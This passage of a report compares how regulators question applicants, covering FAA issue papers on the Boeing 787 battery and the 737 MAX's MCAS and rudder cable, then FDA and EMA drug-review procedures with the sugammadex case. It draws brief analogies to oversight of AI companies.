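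The FAA addressed the gap in Issue Paper SE-9, dated March 2006. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, FAA staff warned there that lithium-ion batteries were much more prone than older types to internal failures that lead to thermal runaway. In thermal runaway, a cell generates heat faster than it can lose it, and may release smoke, flammable liquid or fire. The staff also noted that phone and electric vehicle makers had already had safety problems with the technology.

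According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014), Boeing responded in the same paper that its planned certification tests would show that the design removed the possibility of internal short circuits. An internal short circuit is an unintended electrical connection inside a cell, and it can set off thermal runaway.

The process led to nine special conditions, which the FAA proposed in April 2007 and issued that September. Condition 2 of the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) required that the design "preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". Condition 6 required protection for the aircraft's structure and essential systems against the maximum heat from a short circuit in the battery or its individual cells.

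The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, asked for changes to four of the conditions. For example, it wanted stronger assurances that toxic gas would not enter the cabin and that a battery fire would be unacceptable in any situation. The FAA answered each comment but did not change the conditions, mostly because it thought they or other rules already covered the point.

These requirements were demanding as written, but condition 2 did not specify which failures Boeing had to consider or how to test for them. Boeing and FAA representatives later testified that they had thought uncontrolled heating could happen only if a cell or battery was overcharged. They had also treated only failures that released smoke and fire as relevant to the condition. Boeing therefore worked to show that its battery would not overcharge, which was narrower in scope than condition 2. In that respect its answer resembled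 an evasive one, except that the FAA had accepted the narrower scope too.

Boeing did consider internal short circuits, but it concluded that one would affect only a single cell, partly because of one test in November 2006 by GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the battery. Its engineers drove a steel nail into one cell of a preproduction battery to cause a short circuit. The cell heated and released smoke, but the cells next to it only got warmer. That month, another development battery caught fire at Securaplane, the company that made the charger. Investigators did not establish the cause but suspected an internal short circuit followed by the overcharging of at least one other cell. Boeing approved a redesign that could interrupt charging.

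In January 2007, three months before it published the proposed special conditions, the FAA approved a certification plan that did not include a test for internal short circuits.

Boeing also estimated how often a cell would vent (burst its seal and release its contents). GS Yuasa had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use and none had failed, so Boeing estimated one venting event per 10 million flight hours. The NTSB found no documented analysis of whether the industrial cells had operated in conditions similar to those on an airliner, where altitude changes put extra stress on a cell.

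The 787 entered service in 2011. On 7 January 2013, a mechanic in Boston found heavy smoke and a small flame coming from a battery on a parked Japan Airlines 787. Nine days later, a battery failure forced an All Nippon Airways 787 to make an emergency landing in Japan. The fleet had flown about 52,000 hours, and Boeing's estimate implied 0.005 venting events over that time. Two events are too few to establish a precise rate, but they show that the estimate was far too low. The FAA and authorities in other countries grounded the aircraft.

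The NTSB concluded that the Boston fire began with an internal short circuit in one cell, which went into thermal runaway and set off the cells next to it. Investigators in the United States and Japan then repeated the nail test under different conditions. GS Yuasa's test had left out grounding, the electrical connection between the battery case and the aircraft.

| Test | Grounded? | Temperature | Did runaway spread? |
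|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | Typical of flight, about 10–15°C | No |
| NTSB | Yes, by one wire | 11–14°C | No |
| NTSB | No | 70°C | Yes, to every cell |
| Japanese investigators | Yes | 70°C | Yes |
| Japanese investigators | Yes | 30°C | Yes |
| Japanese investigators | No | 30°C | No |

The battery was approved to operate at up to 70°C, so the hottest tests were within its permitted range. Six tests are too few to separate the effects of heat, grounding and chance, but they show that GS Yuasa's reassuring result depended on how it had set up the test. An applicant could report this result honestly and still mislead a regulator that did not ask about the test conditions.

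The NTSB criticised Boeing for not stating its assumption in the safety assessment, let alone justifying it for all operating conditions. FAA engineers missed this, as did the Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf. The NTSB also looked through the available minutes of monthly meetings between Boeing and the FAA and found no discussion of whether runaway could spread from cell to cell. None of the documents linked each special condition to the related hazards and assumptions, or to the tests that were supposed to show it was met.

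This is a serious failure of the issue-paper process, because in 2006 the FAA had identified the right general hazard and recorded Boeing's promise that tests would rule out internal short circuits. The FAA could simply have asked which of the planned tests would cause an internal short circuit, and what would then happen to the other cells. Boeing would have had to answer that there was no such certification test.

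The FAA might not have known enough to insist on one. By 2000, researchers on US government car-battery programmes had found that internal short circuits could cause thermal runaway with smoke and fire, and that the runaway could spread between cells. The NTSB thought the FAA might have recognised the gap if it had consulted experts like these. It recommended setting up a panel of independent experts for new technologies as early as possible in a project.

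The board also asked the FAA to require the missing test, in which manufacturers would force one cell into thermal runaway with the battery installed as it would be on the aircraft and under the conditions that produce the worst outcome. They would then have to show that the installation could deal with all the hazardous effects, including any spread to other cells. The FAA replied in August 2014 that it was working on a revised industry standard and would use issue papers until then to tell new applicants which tests and analyses were acceptable. The concern in SE-9 had become a test requirement ten years after Boeing first raised the subject.

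By then, Boeing had redesigned the 787's battery, adding insulation between the cells and a sealed steel enclosure that vents outside the aircraft. It had also run tests that the NTSB considered consistent with its recommendations. When a cell in one of the new batteries overheated at Tokyo's Narita airport in January 2014, preliminary information indicated that the enclosure had contained the leak.

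The FAA and Boeing viewed the original certification more favourably. Their joint review concluded in March 2014 that the 787 "was soundly designed" and that both had effective processes for finding and correcting problems, before and after certification. The quick redesign supports the claim that they could correct problems after certification, but several rounds of review had missed a battery flaw that two failures in service later revealed, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they were effective at finding problems beforehand.

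### Europe's version

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses certification review items for much the same purpose as issue papers. These items cover special conditions, equivalent safety findings and disputed methods of compliance, and set out the agency's position, the applicant's position and a conclusion.

Most large aircraft need approval in both the United States and Europe, so an applicant may have to answer similar questions twice. To reduce this duplication, the FAA can write a short cover paper that adopts an acceptable foreign document for the same applicant and project. The FAA still writes its own papers on some subjects, including the certification basis and equivalent levels of safety, even where the two authorities have identical standards.

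However, a second regulator will not necessarily pursue a separate line of questioning. EASA validated the FAA's certification of the 787, and neither agency caught the battery flaw.

### Delay and unfairness

Applicants complain that certification takes too long, but most public figures on delay cover certification as a whole, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay comes from issue papers. As one rough measure, eighteen months passed on the 787 between Boeing's meeting with the FAA about lithium-ion batteries and the March 2006 issue paper, and another eighteen passed before the FAA issued the special conditions. Boeing kept developing the aircraft during those three years, so not all of that time was delay.

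In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported industry complaints that FAA staff interpreted certification standards differently, which could cause delays and raise costs. But the companies and experts it consulted generally agreed that certification contributed to safety and worked well most of the time. Some of the variation came from rules that specify a result and allow several ways of achieving it. The FAA began reviewing small aircraft under new rules of this kind in 2017, and GAO's *Aviation Certification* (2020) found delays in the first reviews. Such rules suit unfamiliar technology, but they give the applicant and the FAA more to argue about when they choose a method of compliance.

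Electric aircraft are a current example. The aviation news outlet AIN (2026) reported GAO findings that the FAA had been considering applications for electric propulsion since 2018 but had not certified any crewed electric aircraft. Only two of 23 projects had received the special airworthiness criteria they needed to proceed. In July 2025, two FAA certification branches were short a combined eight specialists, although FAA officials told the GAO that this was not slowing certification.

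The Aviation Suppliers Association (2010), an industry group, objected that the FAA was using issue papers to set policy and reinterpret its regulations without the protections companies get when an agency makes a rule openly. It also thought it unfair that one applicant could get relief from a rule through an informal equivalent-safety finding while another had to file a formal petition for an exemption. These objections are reasonable. An issue paper is written for one project, but the FAA uses old papers as a reference for later ones, so a company may have to meet a standard it had no chance to comment on.

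The 2014 order has a partial remedy. If the FAA uses an identical paper on many projects, it should treat the policy as mature and suitable for general guidance, such as an advisory circular that any company can read. But this change can be slow. In 2026, nearly two decades after the 787 conditions, the FAA was still writing special conditions for lithium batteries on individual aircraft, including a Honeywell installation on the Boeing 757 (FAA, *Special Conditions*, 2026). The Honeywell batteries are not rechargeable, so the FAA could not simply have reused the 787 text.

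### Which papers can the public see?

The FAA may release an issue paper after closing it and removing sensitive and proprietary information to the applicant's satisfaction. It treats open papers as internal deliberations and withholds them as far as freedom-of-information law allows. Withholding them lets engineers write frankly but prevents outsiders from pointing out a mistake while the applicant can still fix it cheaply.

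The FAA publishes some of the results separately. For each equivalent-safety finding, it posts a memorandum explaining which features compensate for the departure from the rule. It publishes special conditions in the Federal Register, usually with a chance to comment, and takes their text from the issue paper.

Outsiders cannot learn from a published requirement how the applicant intends to meet it. In 2007, the pilots' union commented on an FAA notice that listed the nine proposed conditions for the 787's batteries but did not include Boeing's test plan. The notice showed that Boeing had to prevent uncontrolled heating, but the union could not have learned from it that the FAA had already approved a plan without an internal short-circuit test.

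## Why did aircraft certification miss the danger in the Boeing 737 MAX?

An issue paper helps only if FAA staff know enough to write one and the agency then insists on a proper answer. The FAA failed in both respects with the Boeing 737 MAX, which it certified in March 2017. It never wrote an issue paper on MCAS, the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. It did write one on a rudder control cable, which played no part in either crash, but closed it while its own specialists still thought Boeing had not answered it.

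### What MCAS did

The MAX is a version of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and are mounted in a different position, which affected how it handled in some conditions. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing designed MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to make the MAX handle like earlier models.

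MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It activated based on a single sensor's reading of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If the sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight, and it could do so again after the pilots had raised it.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A colleague sent the flight data to Joe Jacobsen, then an FAA engineer. Jacobsen (2024) told a Senate committee that he saw at once that a faulty sensor reading had caused the stabiliser to move repeatedly. He guessed that the software had an error, and was shocked to learn a few days later that Boeing had deliberately designed it to use one sensor. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in very similar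 circumstances, killing 157.

The pilots had little chance to work out what was happening. John Cox, an accident investigator, told the U.S. House of Representatives that they would have faced about seven failures at once, including a loud device shaking the control column. He also listed maintenance, pilot performance and the airline's regulator among the factors in the Lion Air crash, and thought it was misguided to blame only one or two organisations.

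### What Boeing told the FAA

The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its judgements are harsh, but it draws on about 600,000 pages of records. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2020), which audits the FAA, published a more neutral timeline that begins with Boeing's application in January 2012.

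Boeing mentioned MCAS to the FAA at meetings in 2012 and 2013 but, according to a timeline reported by Insurance Journal (2020), focused on the larger engines and other differences from earlier models.

One reason may be that Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing feature of the 737, while still calling it MCAS among themselves. According to the minutes of an internal Boeing meeting in June 2013, emphasising MCAS as "a new function" might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf approved the plan. The plan also covered a presentation to European regulators, according to a letter from DeFazio and Larsen, the two congressmen who led the House investigation.

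In March 2016, Boeing redesigned MCAS and gave it much more power to lower the nose. At about the same time, it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the manual for flight crews, and the FAA agreed. Three FAA offices needed to know about the redesign:

| FAA office | Its role | Did it know before the Lion Air crash? |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Set pilot training requirements | No |
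| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Supervised the certification work delegated to Boeing | No |
| Seattle Aircraft Certification Office | Took part in test flights | Yes, but it did not tell the others |

The inspector general's auditors heard a similar account. Courthouse News reported that FAA employees involved in flight tests knew of the change, but certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training told the auditors they did not. Boeing had not submitted certification documents describing the increase in power, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). It also had not updated the certification plans that the change affected.

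Boeing also had evidence that its safety assessment relied on a doubtful assumption about how quickly pilots would respond. Early in the programme, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator when MCAS activated without cause, and judged the result "catastrophic". Several of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test between 2015 and 2018, but none told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it.

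### Did Boeing hide MCAS?

Boeing's lawyer told the committee in September 2020 that the participants in the 2013 meeting had agreed to keep the name MCAS and then closed the item. This was true but incomplete. As the committee pointed out, the same record also includes how Boeing would describe the system to people outside the company.

In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about MCAS. The department concluded that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior managers had not facilitated it. In a letter that November, leaders of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure disputed this. They noted that several people had taken part in the 2013 plan and that the minutes identified none of them as technical pilots. They also pointed to a motive higher up in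 the company, since the chief project engineer had acknowledged that avoiding simulator training was a design objective.

A special committee commissioned by the Transportation Department found that the FAA's certification system was not fundamentally flawed and "was followed", according to Aviation Week's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says*. The inspector general later agreed that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but found that gaps in the FAA's guidance had contributed to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS, HSToday reported. These findings are compatible with the House committee's. If a manufacturer can comply with the process without telling the regulator about a simulated catastrophe, compliance is weak evidence that the aircraft is safe.

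The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, concluded in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that FAA staff had received information about MCAS in fragments, spread across disconnected groups. The panel thought that if staff had known the details, they would probably have required an issue paper, because MCAS used the stabiliser in a way that the regulations had never covered. The issue paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the hinged surface that pilots use to raise and lower the nose.

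Jacobsen confirmed that no such paper existed and said he would have been the engineer responsible for its technical content. The panel's conclusion is plausible, but it benefits from hindsight. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the redesign and did not raise an alarm, and the agency's issue paper on the 787's batteries had not prevented two battery failures.

### Company employees who act for the FAA

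Congress has encouraged the FAA to delegate certification work to manufacturers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, and delegation lets them concentrate on what matters most. Under delegation, the same company may employ both the person who asks a safety question and the person who answers it.

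Under an older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who might work for a manufacturer but dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the newer system, called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA authorises a company to appoint its own representatives. Boeing had about 1,500, whom it paid and supervised, and its managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's technical experts. This arrangement spared the FAA many routine enquiries, but the international panel found that it also prevented representatives from freely sharing their concerns.

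Some Boeing employees asked questions about MCAS that were close to the causes of the crashes, but the FAA never heard them. In June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft's trim, one representative asked about the system's ability to activate repeatedly. Boeing reviewed the matter, decided there was "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. Another representative asked how a false angle-of-attack reading would affect MCAS, and colleagues largely dismissed the concern.

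Pressure may have discouraged other questions. In a Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who replied perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Two senior MAX programme managers told the committee that they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem. A whistleblower at the engine maker GE Aviation described a similar conflict of interest. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had to prepare engines to pass certain tests and also conduct those tests for the FAA.

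Delegation also affected the 787's batteries. Michael Collins, an FAA engineer for more than 29 years, testified that during the original certification a specialist had proposed a steel enclosure vented to the outside. FAA managers overruled the specialist and left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who accepted a design without the enclosure. Boeing added one after the FAA grounded the fleet.

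### The rudder cable

The FAA had known about the rudder-cable hazard for decades. In 1989 an engine on a DC-10 broke apart in flight, and the fragments cut the hydraulic lines that worked the flight controls. More than 110 people died in the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa. The FAA already required design precautions to "minimize" the danger from such failures. In 1997 it issued new guidance, drafted by an industry group that Boeing co-chaired. Under this guidance, a single fragment one-third the size of an engine disc should not be able to cause a loss of control. Manufacturers could prevent this by duplicating, separating or shielding the controls.

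Pilots of the 737 control the rudder, which turns the nose left or right, through a single loop of cable. The loop passes through the area where engine fragments might fly. The critical period lasts from when the aircraft reaches 60 knots on the runway until it climbs to 400 feet. If an engine broke apart then and cut the cable, the aircraft would lose thrust on one side and the pilots would lose their main way of steering against the imbalance. At other stages of flight, a separate trim system could move the rudder well enough.

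The FAA accepted the cable on the previous generation of 737s, but warned Boeing in a 1997 issue paper that new engines would reopen the question. The MAX had new engines, and in August 2013, a month after Boeing had settled the aircraft's basic configuration, the FAA asked how Boeing was dealing with the hazard. Boeing replied that the design complied and that changes would be impractical and bring little benefit. In a letter to the FAA, DeFazio and Larsen (2019) noted that Boeing was also concerned about the effect on "resources and program schedules". Airbus gave a similar answer about its A320neo.

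The FAA rejected this answer and sent Boeing an issue paper in March 2014. According to documents published by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing presented eight possible design changes in September and rejected them all. It required any change to remove or effectively minimise the hazard. The change also could not harm performance, create more likely catastrophic failures, or "excessively impact" the MAX programme or the airlines.

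FAA staff agreed with Boeing about four of the options and disagreed about the other four. For example, Boeing argued that a faster rudder trim would introduce a new catastrophic failure and require pilots to readjust the trim whenever their speed changed. The staff replied that the faster trim would not add such a failure, and that pilots already had to readjust the trim after any engine failure. They recommended that Boeing develop its most promising ideas, and noted that certification was still more than two years away.

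### Why FAA managers closed the question

FAA managers closed the issue paper on 21 March 2016. They accepted that the cable did not meet the 1997 guidance, but they allowed Boeing to comply instead by showing that every further change was impractical and that the new engines posed only a negligibly greater threat than earlier 737 engines.

According to Collins, all seven engineers responsible for the technical content and the project pilot refused to agree. The managers answered fourteen objections in writing, including these:

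| Specialists' objection | Managers' reply |
|---|---|
| The FAA seemed to accept that changes were impractical without seeing Boeing's study | The paper had not decided this, and Boeing still had to show it |
| The old engine's good record did not make the aircraft safer if an engine broke apart | Partly agreed, but the same manufacturer's new engine would probably have a low failure rate too |
| The design broke the rule, so Boeing should seek an exemption, with public comment | The rule allowed for practicality, and the decision was within the FAA's discretion |
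| The new engine had more discs and a larger fan, so the threat was greater | Boeing said it could show that the increase was negligible, and would have to do so |

The managers had a reasonable legal case. The 1997 guidance describes one acceptable way to comply, and the regulation requires manufacturers to minimise the hazard, not to eliminate it. The managers also said that they intended their conditions to keep the risk comparable to or lower than that of the previous 737, and that they had recently treated the A320neo similarly.

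The managers' argument about timing was much weaker. In at least five of the fourteen replies, they wrote in nearly the same words that further protection appeared impractical "at this late point in the program". They could have written this about any hazard still in dispute near the end of a project, however serious. FAA staff had raised the matter in 2013 and judged in 2014 that Boeing still had time to make a change. If regulators accept lateness as a reason to close a question, an applicant gains by prolonging the argument.

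Meanwhile, an FAA employee had reported the dispute to an internal safety review board, which appointed a panel of four engineers and two managers. The panel rejected engine reliability as evidence because the regulation assumes that an engine has failed. It thought two changes still looked practical: an automatic system that would move the rudder to compensate for lost thrust, and a pair of separate cables through the danger zone.

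Boeing had objected that two cables would create too much friction. The panel found that Boeing had not supplied data showing that the friction would stop pilots from using the rudder effectively. Boeing had also not responded to a request to let FAA test pilots try the pedals in a simulator. However, FAA staff had agreed with Boeing in 2014 that two cables were unsuitable. The panel concluded that the design would not comply unless Boeing could justify its claim that both changes were impractical.

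The review board endorsed the panel's report. The manager responsible for the decision had already overruled the specialists on the issue paper. He replied to the board that his office had met its intent by following existing rules and procedures. This was an evasive answer from the regulator itself, because the board was concerned about the hazard and he replied about procedure. By Collins's count, at least thirteen engineers, one pilot and four managers had by then opposed the decision. The FAA certified the MAX with the cable unchanged.

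DeFazio and Larsen later called it "nonsensical" to judge a new engine by the record of a completely different one, according to HeraldNet's *New safety issues raised on Boeing 737 Max and 787 Dreamliner*. Airbus, by contrast, had agreed with European regulators to introduce a new rudder design on the A320neo during production, Collins testified.

Timing also mattered in a later dispute about the 787. Boeing stopped fitting a copper foil that protected the wings from lightning, and made about 40 sets of wings without the foil before the FAA had approved the change. The FAA's oversight office rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House committee that manufacturers may build what they like at their own financial risk, as long as they do not deliver it without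 approval. One FAA official thought Boeing had used the finished wings to pressure the agency.

### Have the reforms worked?

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 addresses the FAA's ignorance of MCAS most directly. Section 105 added to the U.S. Code a duty for manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about an airliner, including details of any system that can operate the flight controls or change the flight path without a command from the crew. They must do so even if the FAA has delegated the relevant work, and they must report later changes. The duty depends on what a system does, so Boeing could not avoid it by describing MCAS as part of Speed Trim. In 2023 the FAA issued Notice 8110.118 on this safety-critical information.

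The FAA's 2023 appeal process also changed how disputes are resolved. Independent reviewers must now record whether anyone explicitly considered cost or delivery schedules. In the rudder-cable dispute, they would have found that the managers' own replies mentioned the schedule. But the process does not forbid managers from considering schedules, and a senior official still makes the final decision.

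There is little public evidence on whether these reforms work, and most of it is indirect. According to a 2024 summary by the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, an expert panel on Boeing's safety culture found that employees across the company did not thoroughly understand its safety management procedures. The panel also doubted the FAA's ability to oversee them effectively. These findings are discouraging, but they do not show whether the reforms have led manufacturers to disclose more or the FAA to ask better questions.

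The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has studied the certification of aircraft that, like the MAX, are new versions of old designs. Aviation Week's *FAA’s Amended Type Certificate Process Effective, Can Be Improved, Mitre Finds* reported that MITRE saw "no clear safety benefit" in a time limit on approving new versions, but thought it promising to apply newer rules to safety-critical areas. A broader MITRE study, *Independent Study on the Future State of Type Certification Processes*, followed in November 2025. GAMA, an association of aircraft manufacturers, lists it in *Certification Publications*. The study's subject is how certification should develop, not whether the 2020 disclosure duty has changed what manufacturers report.

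### Finding the question and keeping it open

The FAA could not ask about a redesign that its certification engineers had never heard of. A regulator can reduce this problem by asking questions that do not depend on how the applicant labels its systems. The FAA could have asked Boeing, "Which systems can move a control surface without a pilot's command, and what has changed in each since your last submission?" It could also have asked for every simulator test in which a pilot judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's representatives had no specific duty to volunteer the ten-second result, but an honest reply to that request would have included it.

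Regulators need to put these questions to people who know the answers. The employees who worried about repeated activation and false sensor readings would have been more useful to the FAA than another summary from their managers. A regulator therefore needs a direct and protected way to talk to a company's technical staff, and so do outside evaluators of AI companies.

More questions would have achieved little in the rudder-cable dispute, because FAA specialists had already identified the hazard, rejected Boeing's reply and specified much of the missing evidence. They lacked a default outcome that would put Boeing at a disadvantage if its answer was inadequate. The FAA could have refused to close the paper until its pilots had tried the pedals in the simulator. It could also have ruled out any claim of impracticality that arose from the length of the dispute.

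The FAA could have required a fix without refusing to certify the aircraft. In 2014 its staff had suggested a time-limited exemption, which would have let the MAX enter service on schedule while Boeing developed the fix. Passengers would still have faced the risk for a few years, but Boeing would have had a deadline for removing it.

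## How do drug regulators make applicants repair a weak application?

FAA managers accepted the 737 MAX's rudder cable partly because so little time was left to change it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has less reason to approve a weak drug application because time is short, since it can also meet its review deadline by refusing. If the evidence is still weak at the deadline, the agency can return the application with a list of its problems, and the company may not sell the drug until it has fixed them.

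An application contains the results of laboratory and human studies, details of manufacturing, and the label that the company proposes. Drug companies pay fees towards the cost of review, and in return the FDA commits itself to a timetable. The current one is in the FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, usually called the goals letter. These are the main steps for a drug with a new active ingredient:

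| Step | Standard review | Priority review |
|---|---|---|
| Decision whether to accept the application for review | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Letter on early review issues | By day 74 | By day 74 |
| Mid-cycle call | About halfway through | About halfway through |
| Late-cycle meeting, if no outside committee will discuss the drug | At least 3 months before the deadline | At least 2 months before the deadline |
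| Approval or refusal | 10 months after day 60 | 6 months after day 60 |

The FDA aims to meet the final deadline for 90% of applications.

### Is there enough to review?

During the first 60 days, the FDA checks whether an application is "sufficiently complete to permit a substantive review", according to *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications* in the eCFR, the online text of the federal rules. The agency may refuse to accept an application for review (called refusing to file it) if required information is plainly missing, if part of the application lacks an English translation, or if the company has not stated whether its human trials complied with the rules on ethics review and informed consent.

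The FDA can refuse to file an application, which stops a company from sending in a half-finished one and leaving reviewers to work out what is missing. A refusal implies nothing about whether the drug works. To avoid one, the company can meet the FDA beforehand and agree on what a complete application will contain. They may agree that minor items can follow within 30 days, but the full report of a major clinical trial must be in the initial submission.

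A company that disagrees with a refusal to file can ask for an informal conference within 30 days, and can then insist that the FDA review the application anyway. The FDA calls this filing over protest, and the goals letter sets unattractive terms for it. The agency generally won't send the company information requests or read any amendments, and it holds no mid-cycle call or late-cycle meeting. If the FDA then refuses approval, it will review a resubmission only when staff have time.

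So the regulator still reviews the application, but the company loses the chance to repair it during the review. This penalty works only because applicants benefit from regulators' questions, even though they often complain about them.

### Questions during the review

In the day-74 letter, the FDA lists problems that reviewers noticed during the filing check. FDA staff can then send the company information requests whenever they need more data or an explanation. Under the regulations, they should raise easily correctable faults promptly, especially in chemistry and manufacturing, so that the company can fix them before the deadline.

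The FDA usually waits until the end of a review to raise major scientific doubts, because managers and reviewers must consider them in light of the whole application. This is sensible, but a company could learn of its worst problem last. The scheduled contacts reduce that risk. On the mid-cycle call, the FDA tells the company about significant issues and major safety concerns found so far. At least ten days before the late-cycle meeting (two days for an expedited review), it sends a memorandum on the remaining deficiencies. The official who has authority to sign the decision is expected to attend the meeting.

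For some drugs the FDA also consults an advisory committee of outside experts, whose votes do not bind it.

FDA reviewers normally receive data on individual patients as well as the company's summary of its trials, so they can rerun the analyses themselves. Inspectors can also visit the clinics to compare the submitted data with the original records. These checks make it riskier for a company to submit a misleading summary.

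If a company answers a question with a large amount of new material, such as another trial report, the FDA can extend its deadline by three months, but only once in each review cycle. Except in rare circumstances, it should do so only if the new material could resolve the outstanding deficiencies and lead to approval in that cycle. A company therefore cannot keep a review open by supplying evidence a little at a time.

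Deadlines may still affect the quality of decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA officials disputed the data. If the effect is real, being free to refuse an application does not fully protect reviewers from pressure to finish.

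### The complete response letter

If the FDA decides not to approve an application in its present form, it sends a complete response letter. Until 2008 it sent either an "approvable" or a "not approvable" letter, depending on how far the application fell short. The FDA's *Applications for Approval to Market a New Drug* (2008) replaced both with the complete response letter.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Complete response letter to the applicant* (2012) requires the FDA to describe all the specific deficiencies it has identified in an application. Where possible, the agency also recommends how to fix them. But if the data are clearly inadequate, it can send the letter before inspecting the factories or reviewing the label. A company that fixes every deficiency listed in such an early letter may then face new objections.

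The legal grounds for refusal include these:

- The company did not test the drug's safety by all reasonably applicable methods.
- The results show that the drug is unsafe, or do not show that it is safe.
- There is too little information to decide whether the drug is safe.
- Adequate and well-controlled studies do not provide substantial evidence that the drug works.
- The manufacturing methods or facilities cannot ensure the drug's quality.
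- The proposed label is false or misleading.

If the ground about inadequate safety testing applied to AI models, a regulator could withhold approval because the developer's tests could not have detected the danger.

After a refusal, the company can correct the deficiencies and resubmit, withdraw the application, or ask for a formal hearing. If the company does none of these within a year, the FDA may treat this as a request to withdraw, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). The agency grants reasonable requests for more time.

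The FDA offers the company a meeting about what it must do next. It then sorts resubmissions into two classes. Class 1 covers small matters, such as a revised label or a minor reanalysis of data, and the FDA aims to decide within two months. Class 2 covers everything else, including new trials, and the target is six months. These targets don't include the time the company needs to produce the new evidence.

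A company that thinks the FDA's reviewers are wrong about the science can take the dispute to the director of the reviewing division, then to the head of the office above it, and finally to the head of the drug centre. It can also suggest that the agency consult outside experts. The FDA aims to answer 90% of formal appeals within 30 days. These appeals have to rest on evidence the division already considered, and new data go into a resubmission. The FAA does nearly the opposite, asking for something new when an applicant wants to reopen a concluded issue paper. The FDA's arrangement seems clearer because it separates complaints that reviewers misjudged the evidence from attempts to improve it.

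### Europe stops the clock

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviews most new drugs for the whole European Union. Its scientific committee has up to 210 days to give an opinion, but the count stops whenever the committee is waiting for the company.

Teams from two national regulators lead the assessment. On day 120 the committee sends the company a list of questions, divided into major objections and other concerns. It will not recommend approval while a major objection remains. The assessment clock then stops, normally for up to three months, and the company can ask for more time. The clock restarts at day 121 when the answers arrive.

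By day 180 the committee either gives its opinion or sends the company a list of outstanding issues, which stops the clock again, usually for about a month. The company may also have to defend its case in person. The committee must give its opinion by day 210, and the European Commission then makes the legal decision. A company that receives a negative opinion can ask for a re-examination led by different national teams.

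The FDA's review period continues while the company answers its questions. If the answers are not good enough by the deadline, the FDA refuses the application and a new review cycle begins. The EMA can ask for much the same repairs on day 120 of its review without refusing the application. Comparing the two agencies' first-attempt refusal rates is therefore misleading, because a European application with serious faults may still be in its first review when a similar American one has already been refused.

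The European system avoids the publicity of an early refusal and makes it easy to see who is responsible for a delay. But stopping the review clock works best for questions that a company can answer in a few months. If the answer requires a new trial that will take years, the company will usually have to withdraw and apply again.

### Sugammadex: four reviews of one drug

Surgeons often need a patient's muscles completely relaxed, so anaesthetists give drugs such as rocuronium, which also stop the patient from breathing unaided. Sugammadex reverses the effect within minutes by enclosing the rocuronium molecules. The Dutch company Organon developed sugammadex, and Schering-Plough and then Merck acquired it through mergers.

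The FDA reviewed the drug four times:

| Review | Submitted | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | October 2007 | Refused, July 2008 | Allergic reactions, and possible effects on bleeding |
| 2 | December 2012 | Refused, September 2013 | Doubts about how a trial of allergic reactions was run |
| 3 | October 2014 | Refused, April 2015 | Need for more inspections of the replacement trial |
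| 4 | June 2015 | Approved, December 2015 | |

In March 2008 the FDA's advisory committee unanimously supported approving the first application. But some volunteers in the early trials had shown signs of allergy, and the FDA wanted to know how common and severe such reactions were, especially in people who received the drug more than once. On 31 July 2008, six days after the European Commission approved the drug, the FDA sent a "not approvable" letter, one of the last before the new rule took effect.

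The two authorities differed on how much uncertainty to accept before approval. The FDA had some reason for caution. Anaesthetists already had an older way to reverse muscle relaxants. They would give the drug to many people, many of whom would have surgery again. An allergic reaction is also harder to recognise in an unconscious patient, who cannot report itching or a tight throat.

Merck therefore tested repeated doses on 448 healthy, conscious volunteers. A separate trial of nearly 1,200 people having hip or knee surgery found no increase in bleeding. After Merck resubmitted the application, the FDA planned an advisory committee meeting for July 2013 but cancelled it to assess the findings from an inspection of a site in the allergy trial. In September the FDA refused the drug again because of concerns about how the trial was conducted.

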